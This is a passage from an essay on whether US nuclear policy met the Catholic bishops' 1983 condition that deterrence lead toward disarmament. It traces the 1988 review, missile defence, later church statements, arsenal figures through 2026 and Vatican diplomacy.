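The conference voted to set up a committee to find out whether American strategy met the conditions. The conference's president, Bishop James Malone, told the members that they would work from "the moral principles and moral judgments of the pastoral letter". They were therefore not to reconsider whether deterrence could be acceptable at all, although Shaw wanted them to. Bernardin, by then a cardinal, headed the five-man committee, which also included Cardinal O'Connor.

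More than two years after the bishops set the condition, a committee was now responsible for judging whether the government had met it. But two of its members had helped write the letter, and nobody had settled what should follow if the committee found that the government had failed. Hollenbach suggested that the committee could find fundamental moral flaws in current policy without declaring deterrence itself illegitimate, and he hoped that it would.

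### What the committee found

The committee finished its draft in time for the bishops' meeting in June 1988. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bishops' Panel Stands by OK of A-Deterrence*, it was not satisfied with the progress since 1983 and remained convinced that deterrence was not a stable long-term way to keep the peace. But it took hope from the December 1987 summit between Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, which it saw as evidence of a systematic approach to nuclear diplomacy that had been "barely evident" five years before. It concluded that condemning deterrence would be "too drastic a solution" and embracing it "too simple a response".

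The committee in effect kept the 1983 verdict, partly because a promising summit offered an opportunity, though the original complaint had been about performance. This is fair if the condition requires only a serious purpose, but if it requires results, the committee should have given the government more time and set a date for the next review.

In the National Conference of Catholic Bishops' *Excerpts from Report on the Challenge of Peace and Policy Developments 1983-1988* (1988), the committee welcomed improvements in command and control that would let a government wait out a crisis instead of launching its missiles on warning, but said they were "hardly keeping up" with the growth of the weapons. Stronger command and control was the only 1983 recommendation that the United States could have carried out alone.

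### Missile defence and good intentions

The committee's sharpest judgment was about the Strategic Defense Initiative, which the bishops had not discussed in 1983. Reagan had proposed a defence that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight on 23 March that year, a few weeks before the bishops voted on the letter. The programme, which its critics called Star Wars, soon became the Pentagon's largest research programme. Congress gave it 1.4 billion dollars for 1985 and 3.2 billion for 1987.

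Supporters of the missile defence programme claimed that it was morally better than deterrence, because a government that could shoot down missiles would no longer have to threaten cities. This claim brought the bishops into the debate. The committee agreed that the aim matched important themes of the 1983 letter, but it denied that a good aim could settle whether the programme was moral, "precisely because consequences count". It asked whether the defence would work, whether it would make war less likely, and what it would cost.

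The experts disagreed widely on the first question. George Keyworth, Reagan's former science adviser, told the committee that perhaps a dozen weapons of one kind could overwhelm the Soviet missile force. A study group of the American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, examined directed energy weapons such as lasers, one family of these technologies. It reported that most of the crucial parts needed to improve by several orders of magnitude, and that an informed decision would require a decade or more of research.

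A defence that only partly worked could be worse than none. Suppose each superpower has 1,000 warheads, and one of them builds a shield that can stop 200. If its enemy attacks first with everything, 800 warheads still get through. But if the country with the shield attacks first and destroys all but 200 of the enemy's warheads, the shield can stop whatever comes back. The shield does little against a surprise attack but makes launching one look much safer. The committee listed this among the risks. The enemy might therefore feel pressed to strike early, before the shield was finished.

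Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, had already insisted that any defence must be able to survive an attack and must cost less to extend than it would cost the Soviet Union to defeat. The administration had therefore accepted tests much like the committee's. The committee added that a programme without a clear consensus among experts should not take money while human needs went unmet.

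It concluded that proposals to press for deployment "do not measure up to the moral criteria". The government could continue research, but only within the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.

Conservatives attacked this part of the report most. In *Catholic Bishops and Strategic Defense*, a lecture for the Heritage Foundation, Bullert (1989) accused the bishops of consequentialism, the view that only results make an act right or wrong, which they had rejected in 1983. He misread them, because they held that a bad intention is enough to make an act wrong but had never taught that a good one is enough to make it right. In paragraph 181 they had applied the same rule to deterrence, refusing to accept that a policy was moral just because officials did not mean to hit civilians.

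Bullert had stronger complaints. General James Abrahamson, who ran the programme, wrote to Bernardin that nobody had asked his organisation for technical information. Bernardin replied that the committee had spent "most of one day" with administration officials, a short time for so complicated a subject. Bullert also saw that opponents can defeat a programme that must command a consensus just by continuing to disagree. His estimate that the first stage of deployment would take little more than one per cent of the federal budget weakens the argument from cost but not the argument from stability.

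The committee's reasoning about missile defence also applies to the government's claims about disarmament. If Reagan's wish to protect civilians did not make his missile shield moral, a president's wish to disarm does not show that he is using deterrence as a step toward disarmament, and the committee would have to look at what he had done.

### The vote at Collegeville

The bishops met at Collegeville, Minnesota, and voted on 25 June 1988. Just before the vote, O'Connor asked to remove the phrase "morally deficient" from the passage on missile defence, and Bernardin agreed. Bullert explains that the phrase had seemed to imply that the programme was a sin. Removing it softened the language but did not change the judgment. The amended report then passed unanimously, according to Crisis Magazine's *Good News from Collegeville*. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) put the number of bishops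 at about 250.

The 1988 *Stars and Stripes* article *Bishops OK nuclear policy report, stops short of calling for disarmament* reported that the bishops still thought deterrence morally flawed but acceptable if tied to arms control and disarmament efforts.

The vote was unanimous despite serious disagreement. Archbishop Joseph Ryan, who was responsible for Catholics in the armed forces, wanted the whole section on missile defence rewritten, and asked why the Soviets were so anxious to stop the programme if it could not work. He also argued that if the government had followed the bishops' 1983 advice on a halt, there would have been no treaty on intermediate-range missiles, since the United States would have had nothing to trade. That is a good objection to the halt, though it does not show that the rest of the build-up served disarmament.

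Pax Christi made the opposite complaint, that the report did not condemn deterrence outright. Ten years later, 75 bishops did so in Pax Christi USA's *The Morality of Nuclear Deterrence* (1998).

### Whether leaving must be safer than staying

The committee took its rule that a move beyond deterrence must not put the world in greater danger from a 1976 Vatican statement to the United Nations. It applied the rule to missile defence, but the same reasoning probably explains why it found condemnation too drastic. Giving up the American deterrent while the Soviet Union kept its own might bring on the war or domination that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

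This rule is sensible, but combined with the bishops' condition it may mean there is never a right time to withdraw acceptance. Disarmament stalls when the superpowers distrust each other, which is also when giving up the weapons looks most dangerous. When relations improve, giving them up looks safer, but by then the two sides are negotiating and the condition seems to be met. In 1985 Gumbleton's group could point to new missiles and stalled talks, but a move to disarm would have looked reckless. By 1988 Bernardin's committee could point to a summit as a sign that the condition was being met.

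A government can even benefit from its own failure. If the owners of the unsafe dam stop lowering the water and let builders put up more houses below it, emptying the dam becomes more dangerous every year, and the owners can cite this danger as their reason for waiting.

The rule also favours keeping nuclear weapons because it compares the two options at a single moment. Suppose that giving them up carried a single one in ten chance of catastrophe, while keeping them carried a one in a hundred chance every year. Keeping them would be ten times safer in any given year, so a government that applied the rule every January would always keep them. After eleven years, though, the accumulated risk of keeping them would have passed one in ten.

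Nobody knows how likely deterrence is to fail, or how likely the West would be to lose its freedom if it gave up nuclear weapons. Hollenbach reports a 1985 debate in which Michael Quinlan, a Catholic who had worked in the British Ministry of Defence, judged the first many times less likely than the second. He was comparing the chances of two disasters, one of which might be much worse than the other. The philosopher Robert Goodin thought such estimates worthless, and objected that deterrence meant "playing the odds without knowing the odds". Hollenbach answered that the odds under disarmament are just as uncertain. When neither side can prove its case, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof, and the committee's rule puts it on those who want to give up deterrence.

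The American bishops did not set even a rough time limit, as Quinlan's opponent Sydney Bailey did. Bailey held that a government could legitimately keep nuclear weapons only while it worked vigorously to stop relying on them, and he guessed that this might take "perhaps a decade or more".

The best defence of the bishops is Hollenbach's distinction between current policy and deterrence as such. A church can oppose one missile, or ask the government to withdraw the short-range weapons most likely to be overrun, without demanding that the country give up its whole arsenal. Neither step would leave the country undefended. The committee enforced the condition in this way when it opposed deploying missile defences. The condition had some force even before that, because Gumbleton's group used it to make the conference hold a review and officials had to come and explain themselves.

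This reply works well for new weapons, since a government that never deploys a missile defence is no worse protected than before. It works less well for the promise that deterrence would end, because a government could cancel every weapon the bishops opposed, keep the thousands it already had, and face no further objection. The bishops could have fixed this by setting dates only for the steps they thought safe and announcing that they would reconsider their toleration of deterrence if the government missed them. Missing a date would then have had a consequence without requiring immediate disarmament.

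### The Methodist refusal and the conservative complaint

In 1986 the bishops of the United Methodist Church, which had ten million members, withdrew their acceptance of deterrence. In their letter *In Defense of Creation*, quoted in Sojourners, they ruled that churches could no longer bless deterrence, "even as a temporary warrant" for keeping nuclear weapons. The vote was unanimous. The Associated Press counted about 100 bishops and the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Nuclear Stand Creates Heat for Cleric* counted 58, possibly because 50 of the 110 members of the bishops' council were retired.

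They reached this verdict partly by applying the Catholic test. They argued that "unrelenting arms escalation" had undermined the moral case for deterrence even as an interim ethic, and that deterrence no longer helped disarmament, if it ever had. Krol had predicted that the Catholic Church would take this step.

Rejecting deterrence did not free the Methodists from the problem of how to end it. *Methodists Seek Freeze on A-Arms* (1986), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, records that the Methodist letter's main drafters admitted a conflict in condemning even the temporary keeping of arsenals without demanding that the United States eliminate its own at once. They wanted reciprocal steps with the Soviet Union and some risky ones that the United States would take alone. In practice this was toleration, the position the Catholic bishops had given up in 1983, and Grisez's objection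 to Krol therefore applies to the Methodists as well.

Bishops can withdraw their moral acceptance of deterrence without immediately making the world more dangerous, because a church's change of position does not itself remove any missiles. The Catholic committee's fear of a dangerous departure from deterrence was a stronger reason for governments to move carefully than for bishops to keep calling the policy acceptable.

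Twelve of the roughly 75 Methodists in Congress had objected to the first draft of the Methodist bishops' letter, saying that the bishops had not considered the Soviet threat adequately. The letter's lasting effect is doubtful. In Political Theology's *On the 25th Anniversary of the United Methodist Bishops*, a theologian recounts speaking to a Methodist congregation in Des Moines 25 years later, where older members remembered the letter but knew of no significant follow-up. One congregation is weak evidence, but it suggests that an outright refusal can have as little lasting effect as a condition that nobody enforces.

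Robert Tucker, a Johns Hopkins strategist known as a hawk, wanted to drop the condition instead. He admired much of the letter, including its scepticism about limited nuclear war. But he thought a world without nuclear weapons was an almost utopian hope, and that the case for deterrence should not depend on progress toward it. He wanted governments to make deterrence as effective as possible and to limit the destruction if it failed. He admitted that these aims can conflict, because the most frightening threat may be the best at preventing war and the worst to carry out. Tucker is more candid than an official who claims to want disarmament and never expects it. But his position makes deterrence permanent, and a Catholic could not adopt it without rejecting the pope's view as well as the bishops'.

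Bullert's most useful criticism was that the bishops had never announced a "morally acceptable rate for dismantling deterrence". He offered it as a sign of their vagueness, but Gumbleton could have made the same complaint. With an agreed rate, both men could have checked the number of warheads each year to see whether the government was meeting the condition.

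## Whether deterrence became a step toward disarmament

Nobody ever agreed on a rate for dismantling deterrence, but within four years of the bishops' vote at Collegeville the Soviet Union had broken up, and Washington and Moscow were retiring thousands of warheads. In 1993 the whole conference cautiously concluded that this met the bishops' condition that deterrence be a step toward disarmament. In 1998 a large minority of American bishops firmly concluded that the condition was not being met.

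### The conference's statement of 1993

The bishops marked the tenth anniversary of their letter with a shorter reflection, *The Harvest of Justice is Sown in Peace* (National Conference of Catholic Bishops, 1993), adopted on 17 November 1993. In it, they reported that Catholics disagreed about whether the conditional acceptance of deterrence still held. Some thought it did, because the nuclear powers had made large cuts, including many of the most destabilising weapons, and still needed part of what was left. Others wanted to withdraw it, because the Soviet threat had gone and the nuclear powers seemed unwilling to accept elimination. These critics also asked how the United States could tell other countries to do without weapons that it considered morally necessary for itself.

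The bishops still considered their conditional acceptance of deterrence "a useful guide". They saw progress toward meeting the 1983 conditions but said that "even more dramatic progress" was "the only basis for the continued moral legitimacy of deterrence".

They also made the conditions stricter. In 1983 "progressive disarmament" could have meant a series of reductions with no agreed end. Now the bishops wrote that eventually abolishing nuclear weapons should be "a policy goal" and not merely a moral ideal. A policy goal requires more than a president's stated hope for a world without nuclear weapons. The defence department has to plan how to get from ten thousand warheads to one thousand and then to none, and the navy has to explain how a new submarine meant to serve for forty years fits that plan.

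The bishops also narrowed the purposes for which they accepted deterrence. One sentence of the 1983 letter had left room for using nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet tank offensive, at least until NATO found another defence. In 1993 they asked the United States to promise never to use nuclear weapons first and to "unequivocally reject" using them to deter any non-nuclear threat. Once the Soviet army had left central Europe, they no longer saw a need for the exception.

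Under a further, new requirement, the nuclear powers could keep their deterrents temporarily only if they also led in building a more just and stable international order. This is hard to test, because a government can cite almost any aid programme or peacekeeping mission as evidence. It is much easier to check whether a government has made eliminating nuclear weapons a policy goal, and the bishops who returned to the subject five years later relied on that test.

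### The verdict of the Pax Christi bishops in 1998

In June 1998, weeks after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, bishops who belonged to Pax Christi published their own evaluation of nuclear deterrence. Both available copies list the same 73 signers, though the heading on one gives the number as 75. Nearly a third of the signers had retired. Five of the six bishops who had demanded a review in 1985 signed, and so did John Roach, who as president of the conference had chosen Bernardin's committee.

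They listed three conditions from 1983 and found that American policy met none of them. Their list differs slightly from the one in paragraph 188. It replaces sufficiency, the criterion on which the government could show the most progress, with the warning from paragraph 186 that deterrence is not a long-term basis for peace.

They found that deterrence, intended as an interim policy, had become permanent. The US Department of Energy planned to spend 60 billion dollars over a dozen years on its Stockpile Stewardship programme, which would maintain existing warheads and simulate nuclear tests on computers. The programme's timetable ran to 2065, eighty-two years after the bishops' letter.

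A plan that runs for another sixty-seven years is hard to describe as interim. The spending is weaker evidence, because any government that keeps a deterrent without testing it has to pay for a program like this. The United States had stopped explosive testing in 1992, as the bishops had long wanted, and simulation allowed its laboratories to check old warheads without detonating them.

The signers also found that the government had widened the purpose of nuclear weapons. They cited a 1997 presidential directive, only partly public, and a report by a research group critical of nuclear policy. On their account, the United States now meant to deter chemical and biological attacks, as well as threats to its vital interests, and might use nuclear weapons first against countries that had none. The weapons' role was already broad in 1983, when NATO threatened to use them first against a Soviet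 invasion, so "widened" may be the wrong word. By 1998 the government was applying an old policy to new enemies, with less justification because none of them could overrun Western Europe.

Finally, the signers wrote that the United States had "no intention, or policy position" of eliminating its weapons. This was too strong as a description of stated policy, because in 1995 the American government had joined the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in endorsing elimination as the ultimate goal. But nothing in the plans the signers cited led to elimination. The signers could also appeal to the International Court of Justice, which had advised in 1996 that states must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and conclude them.

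Their one clear mistake was to say that in 1983 the bishops had judged any use of nuclear weapons unjustified. They cited paragraph 150, which rules out only starting a nuclear war. The error made the earlier letter look more absolute than it was, but it does not affect their three findings.

The signers concluded from these findings, as the 1983 letter had not, that deterrence as a national policy "must be condemned as morally abhorrent" because it served as the excuse for keeping and developing the weapons. Krol had predicted this condemnation if hope of disarmament disappeared. It was not binding, since they spoke for themselves and the conference had not withdrawn its acceptance of deterrence. The signers wanted the nuclear powers to begin a process that would eventually eliminate the weapons, but did not ask the United States to disarm overnight.

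### The record at three dates

The table applies the criteria of purpose, amount and direction to 1983, 1998 and 2026. The warhead counts cover military stockpiles, the weapons that the armed forces hold for possible use, and exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| | 1983 | 1998 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | NATO keeps the option of first use against a Soviet invasion | US keeps the option of first use; chemical and biological threats join the list | US keeps the option of first use; Russia has added cases in which it might use nuclear weapons |
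| Amount, US | Somewhat over 20,000 | About 10,700 | About 3,700 |
| Amount, Russia (Soviet Union in 1983) | Over 30,000 | Uncertain, but well over 10,000 | About 4,400 |
| Direction, treaties | SALT II unratified; talks under way in Geneva | Treaties on intermediate-range and long-range missiles in force; more cuts stalled | No treaty limits on either arsenal |
| Direction, new weapons | MX, Pershing II and Trident II on the way | No new US warhead design; large upkeep programme | Replacement of nearly the whole US arsenal, including a new warhead design |
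| Direction, testing | Both superpowers test underground | Both have stopped; test ban signed but not in force | Test ban still not in force; accusations of secret tests |

The United States has done best on the amount of disarmament. It does worse on the direction of its policy in 2026 than it did in 1998, and it has never met the standard the bishops set in 1993 for the purpose of deterrence.

### What the weapons are for

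In November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, the first three-way meeting of American, Chinese and Russian leaders. According to Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, the White House announced that they had reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The bishops had opposed all talk of winnable nuclear wars, so the three governments agreed with them on this point, at least in words. But a leader can believe that nobody wins a nuclear war and still threaten to start one, and the announcement did not rule out first use.

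Russia's declared policy has moved further from the bishops' standard. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) report that a November 2024 revision, which they connect with the war in Ukraine, appeared to widen the range of situations in which Russia could use nuclear weapons. Analysts writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) find that Russia seems to be modernizing its nuclear forces partly to make up for weak conventional forces, and also to keep its prestige and its parity with the United States. Russia has thus adopted NATO's argument that nuclear weapons can make up for weaker conventional forces, which the alliance used in 1983 when it feared Soviet tanks.

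The bishops addressed their criteria to their own government, and Russian doctrine does not excuse American doctrine. The United States conducted no formal review of its nuclear policy in 2025, so the existing policy remained, including the option of first use.

### How many are enough

The standard public count, the Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues 2025, since updated), puts the world total at 12,187 warheads at the beginning of 2026, down 83 per cent from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986. The United States had 5,042 and Russia 5,420, counting retired warheads.

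SIPRI publishes the same total, but this isn't independent confirmation because the same analysts produce both counts. Governments disclose little, and official data on deployed missiles ended when the last treaty expired. One outside check is the March 2026 testimony to Congress by the commander of the American nuclear forces, who said Russia's stockpile held about 4,600 warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate about 4,400. The difference is small compared with the decline since 1986.

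The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they retired earlier. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia dismantles between 50 and 200 a year and has about 1,020 waiting, enough for five to twenty years. But the stockpiles of usable weapons have started to grow. Kristensen and Korda count about 130 more warheads in these stockpiles in January 2026 than a year earlier, though part of the increase comes from new information about Russia. China's stockpile rose from about 600 to 620, and France and Britain have announced higher numbers or higher ceilings.

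Whether 3,700 warheads are sufficient or excessive depends on their purpose. Kristensen and colleagues point out that only the United States and Russia see a need for more than a few hundred. France keeps about 290 in its stockpile to deter Russia, and the United States has almost thirteen times as many. An American official could answer that his country protects allies on two continents and has to deter Russia and China together. He could add that aiming at missile silos and bases takes more warheads than aiming at cities, and that the bishops themselves preferred military targets.

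Respect for civilians can increase the number of warheads needed, which makes the bishops' criteria awkward to apply. But the bishops accepted deterrence only to prevent nuclear attack. For that, the United States needs enough warheads that can survive a first strike and still reach targets an enemy values, but not enough to destroy every enemy silo. On the bishops' terms, the arsenal of 2026 is far closer to sufficiency than that of 1983, though probably still above it.

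### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers but did not limit warheads in storage. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) describes how the treaty failed. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Putin suspended Russia's participation. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and for the first time in more than half a century no agreement capped the two largest arsenals.

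Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The offer resembles the independent initiatives the bishops recommended in 1983. Trump called it a good idea, according to *Reuters* (2026), a summary of the agency's reporting on the Bulgarian site Fakti.bg, but his government never answered. It wanted a treaty that included China. China refused, arguing that the United States and Russia should first cut their much larger arsenals.

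The American position has some merit. A promise without inspections is hard to trust, especially from a government that has suspended the underlying treaty, and a treaty between two countries cannot restrain China, whose arsenal has tripled since 2020. Still, accepting the offer for a year would have done the United States little harm, and it could have talked to China in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* records that Russian officials said they would go on observing the main limits as long as the United States did. Each side's restraint therefore depends on the other's, and nobody inspects either.

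Putin's offer had another condition, that the United States not upset the balance, in particular by building up its missile defences. The Trump administration is planning a missile shield called Golden Dome. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts its expected cost at 1.2 trillion dollars, citing an outside estimate. Bernardin's committee had warned in 1988 that such a shield could make a first strike look safer. One cannot tell whether Putin would have kept his word without the planned shield, but his terms are the kind of evidence the committee had asked people to consider.

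Talks after the expiry produced nothing. American officials met Russian negotiators in Geneva on 23 February and planned to meet the Chinese the next day. *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026), in the Hanoi newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, reported that by October Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was calling the lack of any treaty "extremely dangerous". Before the Shenzhen summit, officials told journalists not to expect a major deal, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) in The Straits Times.

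At the summit the leaders promised to hold dialogues on reducing nuclear risks but reached no agreement on numbers of weapons. Xi called for a world free of nuclear weapons, while China continues to add to its own. Trump was franker, saying, "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them." The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told reporters that the meeting could be a starting point, but that there were no grounds for expecting formal bilateral or trilateral talks soon. *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik, reported his remarks.

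### New weapons with long lives

The American nuclear programme of 2026 includes many projects to which the criterion of direction applies. Kristensen and Korda list a new land-based missile called Sentinel, at least twelve Columbia-class submarines, at least a hundred B-21 bombers, new versions of the B61 bomb, a nuclear cruise missile for the navy, and the W93, which will be the first new warhead design the United States has fielded since the end of the Cold War.

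The submarines are the easiest to justify because they are hard to find and so pass the bishops' test of stability. Their only bearing on disarmament is that the navy will still be fitting them with a new missile well into the 2040s.

Sentinel is harder to justify. Like the MX, it will sit in silos in known locations, though today's American silo missiles carry one warhead each, while the MX carried ten. The programme will cost about 81 per cent more than planned and is at least four years late, so the air force now expects to keep the old Minuteman missiles until 2050. Kristensen and Korda believe that the Pentagon dismissed cheaper alternatives that looked workable. Silo missiles do poorly on the bishops' test of stability, so the government needs a stronger reason for renewing the whole class than the age of the existing ones.

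The navy's cruise missile most plainly fails as a step toward disarmament. The United States promised in 1992 not to develop such a weapon, and Kristensen and Korda note that it might now cause the first significant growth in the American stockpile since 1996. Supporters can argue that the missile is a bargaining chip, since the Pentagon wrote in 2018 that it might reconsider the missile if Russia reduced its short-range nuclear weapons and returned to its treaty obligations. But Russia has not met those conditions, and with no talks under way, the missile is becoming an ordinary weapon.

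Total spending is harder to compare across the years because the figures cover different things. Hansen (2013), writing in the magazine *America* on the letter's thirtieth anniversary, put the cost of maintaining and modernizing 1,737 deployed weapons at more than $30 billion a year, or about $17 million per weapon. He concluded that the nuclear states had "institutionalized" deterrence, the same word the Pax Christi bishops had used. He wrote this three years after the United States signed New START, when relations with Russia were much better than they are now.

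Testing is the one part of the direction criterion where the gains of the 1990s have mostly held. The United States and Russia stopped explosive tests at the start of that decade, but the 1996 test ban treaty has never come into force, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reports that American officials have accused China of testing in secret, which China denies. A headline on the same site reported that Putin was ready to resume tests if the United States did so first.

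### The case that the condition was met for a time

The best argument for the government rests on the decade from 1987. That year's treaty eliminated the Pershing II. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced, without waiting for a treaty, that the United States would bring home its ground-launched short-range weapons and remove short-range weapons from its ships. Gorbachev responded in kind within days. START I, the first treaty to cut long-range weapons, came into force in 1994.

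The six recommendations in paragraph 191 are a fair test of whether deterrence became a step toward disarmament. By 1996 the superpowers had cut their arsenals deeply. They had withdrawn most of the short-range weapons that the bishops thought dangerous, including those near a likely front line. They had stopped testing and signed a test ban. The United States had no new warhead in production, and both sides had taken some of their forces off alert. No government had done all of this because the bishops asked, but the bishops' condition concerned what governments did, not whose advice they followed. Kristensen and colleagues find that by far the largest part of the reduction since 1986 took place in the 1990s.

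Critics reply that governments can make deep cuts in their arsenals without intending to give up the rest. In their view, the reductions did some good but did not begin disarmament, because the United States and Russia gave up only the warheads they no longer needed. Both countries also kept the ability to reverse some of the cuts. The United States still has about 1,930 usable warheads in storage and could load many of them onto existing missiles, which some American advocates now want it to do in response to China.

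The strength of this objection depends on which text one applies. Cuts on the scale of the 1990s surely counted as progressive disarmament under the 1983 wording alone, but under the 1993 wording they counted only if they led toward zero. Although the bishops spelled out this goal after the cuts had begun, it was already part of the condition, because John Paul II, from whom they took the condition, had asked for total disarmament in 1982.

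Whatever one thinks of the 1990s, the United States does not meet the condition in 2026. It left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and Russia then dropped START II, which would have abolished land-based missiles with several warheads. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2019. In May 2026 a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Even Krol's 1979 test, which required only negotiations that give real hope of reductions, would be difficult to pass after what Ryabkov said in November.

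### Whether deterrence was the step

Defenders of deterrence usually claim that the arsenals shrank because of it. Deterrence may have prevented war until relations between the United States and the Soviet Union improved. Or one side may have run out of money for its weapons, or new leaders may have come to power who did not share the old hostility. The reductions alone don't show which explanation is right.

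The 1987 treaty is the strongest evidence that deterrence helped. In 1981 Reagan set out the terms on which he would give up the Pershing II. NATO deployed the missile in 1983, and the treaty came close to those terms. But Soviet negotiators walked out when the missiles arrived and settled only after Gorbachev came to power. He wanted to spend less on weapons and improve relations with the West, and another Soviet leader might not have accepted the same offer.

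The bishops' 1993 statement included a rival explanation for the large arms cuts, quoted from John Paul II's account of the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe. He wrote that most people had thought only another war could overturn the order left by the Second World War, but that "the nonviolent commitment of people" who refused to yield to force had overturned it instead. If he was right, strikers and demonstrators brought about the political change that made the cuts possible. Deterrence might still have kept the peace while they organised, without itself causing disarmament. In 1980 John Paul II had thought that it probably had prevented a major war.

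The number of warheads can change for reasons that have little to do with deterrence or disarmament. Voronoi (2026), a data-graphics site, puts the peak of the American stockpile at more than 31,000 warheads in the late 1960s. By 1983 the stockpile had fallen by roughly a quarter, although the Cold War continued and no treaty required the reduction. The armed forces had replaced many old weapons with fewer, better ones.

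Deterrence may have been necessary for the cuts in nuclear arsenals, but it cannot explain them by itself, because it was present throughout. The two powers deterred each other while the world's arsenals grew to 70,300 warheads in 1986 and while they shrank sharply in the 1990s. They still deter each other now, as usable stockpiles grow again.

The records of the Soviet leadership from 1985 to 1991 are the most direct evidence. If they showed that Gorbachev's colleagues gave way because Pershing IIs could reach their command posts in minutes, the defenders of deterrence would have a strong case. Their case would be weak if the discussions were mostly about money and reform. American planning papers would help show whether the government intended deterrence as a step toward disarmament. The relevant evidence would be that an administration had set a force level as a stage on the way to a lower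 one and had written down what would allow further reductions.

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them around 1990, when the war on its borders was ending and its white government was preparing to give up power. Political change was enough to bring this about without arms talks. But South Africa had a tiny arsenal and no nuclear rival, so its example shows only that a country can give up its deterrent without negotiating.

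The next few years will also be a rough test of whether deterrence leads to disarmament. Since February 2026 the United States and Russia have had no agreed limits on their nuclear arsenals. If deterrence tends to produce disarmament, the danger and cost of renewed competition should push them back into negotiations, as some historians think it did in the 1980s. If the arsenals grow instead, the cuts of the 1990s will look more like a product of the politics of the time. One case could not settle the question, since a change of president in either country might produce the same result.

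The bishops asked their government to use deterrence as a step toward disarmament, not to prove that deterrence causes disarmament. Their condition concerns what a government does with the time that deterrence gives it. On that reading, the late 1990s count more heavily against the United States than 2026 does. In 1998 the United States was helping Russia to dismantle its warheads while its own Department of Energy was planning for a nuclear deterrent in 2065. In 2026 it faces a hostile Russia and a growing Chinese arsenal.

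## The popes' turn against possessing nuclear weapons

The American bishops based their acceptance of deterrence on a sentence by John Paul II, who had called it morally acceptable as a step toward disarmament. By 1993, during his papacy, his diplomats were arguing that deterrence was an obstacle to disarmament. Pope Francis condemned the possession of nuclear weapons in 2017 and called it immoral in 2019. Catholics disagree about whether he changed the Church's teaching or only concluded that John Paul's condition was no longer being met.

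### The Holy See's diplomats, 1993 to 2005

The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, has an observer's seat at the United Nations. A speech by its representative there is good evidence of its position, but the speech is a diplomatic statement rather than an act of the pope's teaching office, and does not bind Catholics in the way papal teaching can.

Archbishop Renato Martino represented the Holy See at the UN through the 1990s. On 25 October 1993 he told the UN's disarmament committee that "nuclear deterrence prevents genuine nuclear disarmament" (Martino 1993, *Statement By H.E. Arch. Renato R. Martino on General debate*). He added that deterrence gave the nuclear powers an unacceptable dominance over other nations, encouraged arms races and used up money that the poorest half of the world needed. Three weeks later the American bishops still found their conditional acceptance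 "a useful guide". They were relying on a pope whose representative had just said that deterrence prevented the disarmament it was supposed to lead to.

Martino's claim is too broad. In the same speech he welcomed the "radical reductions" in nuclear weapons since the end of the Cold War, which the superpowers had made while still deterring each other. He may be right, though, about the last stage of disarmament. A government that believes its safety depends on nuclear weapons can go from ten thousand warheads to one thousand without changing its mind, but it would have to change its mind to give up the last hundred.

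Martino's language became harsher. In an October 1997 speech at the UN, he accused the nuclear powers of clinging to "outmoded rationales for nuclear deterrence" (*Vatican Speech to the First Committee*, 1997). The journal Disarmament Diplomacy left the speech out of its report on the UN debate, but printed extracts after two readers objected. Its editor agreed that the speech was perhaps the clearest condemnation of nuclear weapons the Vatican had ever issued. In 1999 the Holy See repeated another statement from its speeches of those years, that nuclear weapons "cannot be justified" and "deserve condemnation".

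Martino (2002) was more careful in *Intervention by H.E. Msgr. Renato R. Martino at the First Committee*, saying there could be "no moral acceptance of military doctrines that embody the permanence of nuclear weapons". This wording would still allow a deterrent that was really being phased out, but Martino did not think the existing ones were. In 2000 the nuclear powers had given an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals and agreed to thirteen practical steps. He found that they were not carrying out the steps, and one of the treaties the steps relied on, which limited missile defences, was no longer in force.

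His successor, Celestino Migliore, spoke at the 2005 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a month after John Paul's death. Migliore (2005), in *Intervention by the Holy See at the 2005 Review Conference*, recalled the "limited acceptance" that Rome had given deterrence during the Cold War and the condition attached to it. He said the Holy See had never accepted deterrence as permanent and it was time "to re-examine the whole strategy". He was more cautious than Martino had been in 1997, and did not say that the acceptance had ended.

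### Benedict XVI and the paper of 2014

The pope's annual message for the World Day of Peace, on 1 January, is papal teaching in his own name, roughly equal in rank to the message John Paul sent to the UN in 1982. In his first such message, *In Truth, Peace*, Benedict XVI (2005) called the point of view of governments that count on nuclear arms for their security "not only baneful but also completely fallacious". He wrote that a nuclear war would have no victors, only victims.

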